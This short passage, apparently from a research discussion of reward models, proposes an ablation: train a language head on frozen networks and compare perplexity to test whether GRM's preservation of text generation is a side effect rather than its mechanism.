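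The researcher could then train a new language head on each frozen network and measure its perplexity on general text. The results would be most informative if training the reward head first matched GRM's accuracy but gave noticeably worse perplexity. Preserving the ability to generate text would then be a side effect of GRM and not the reason it works.
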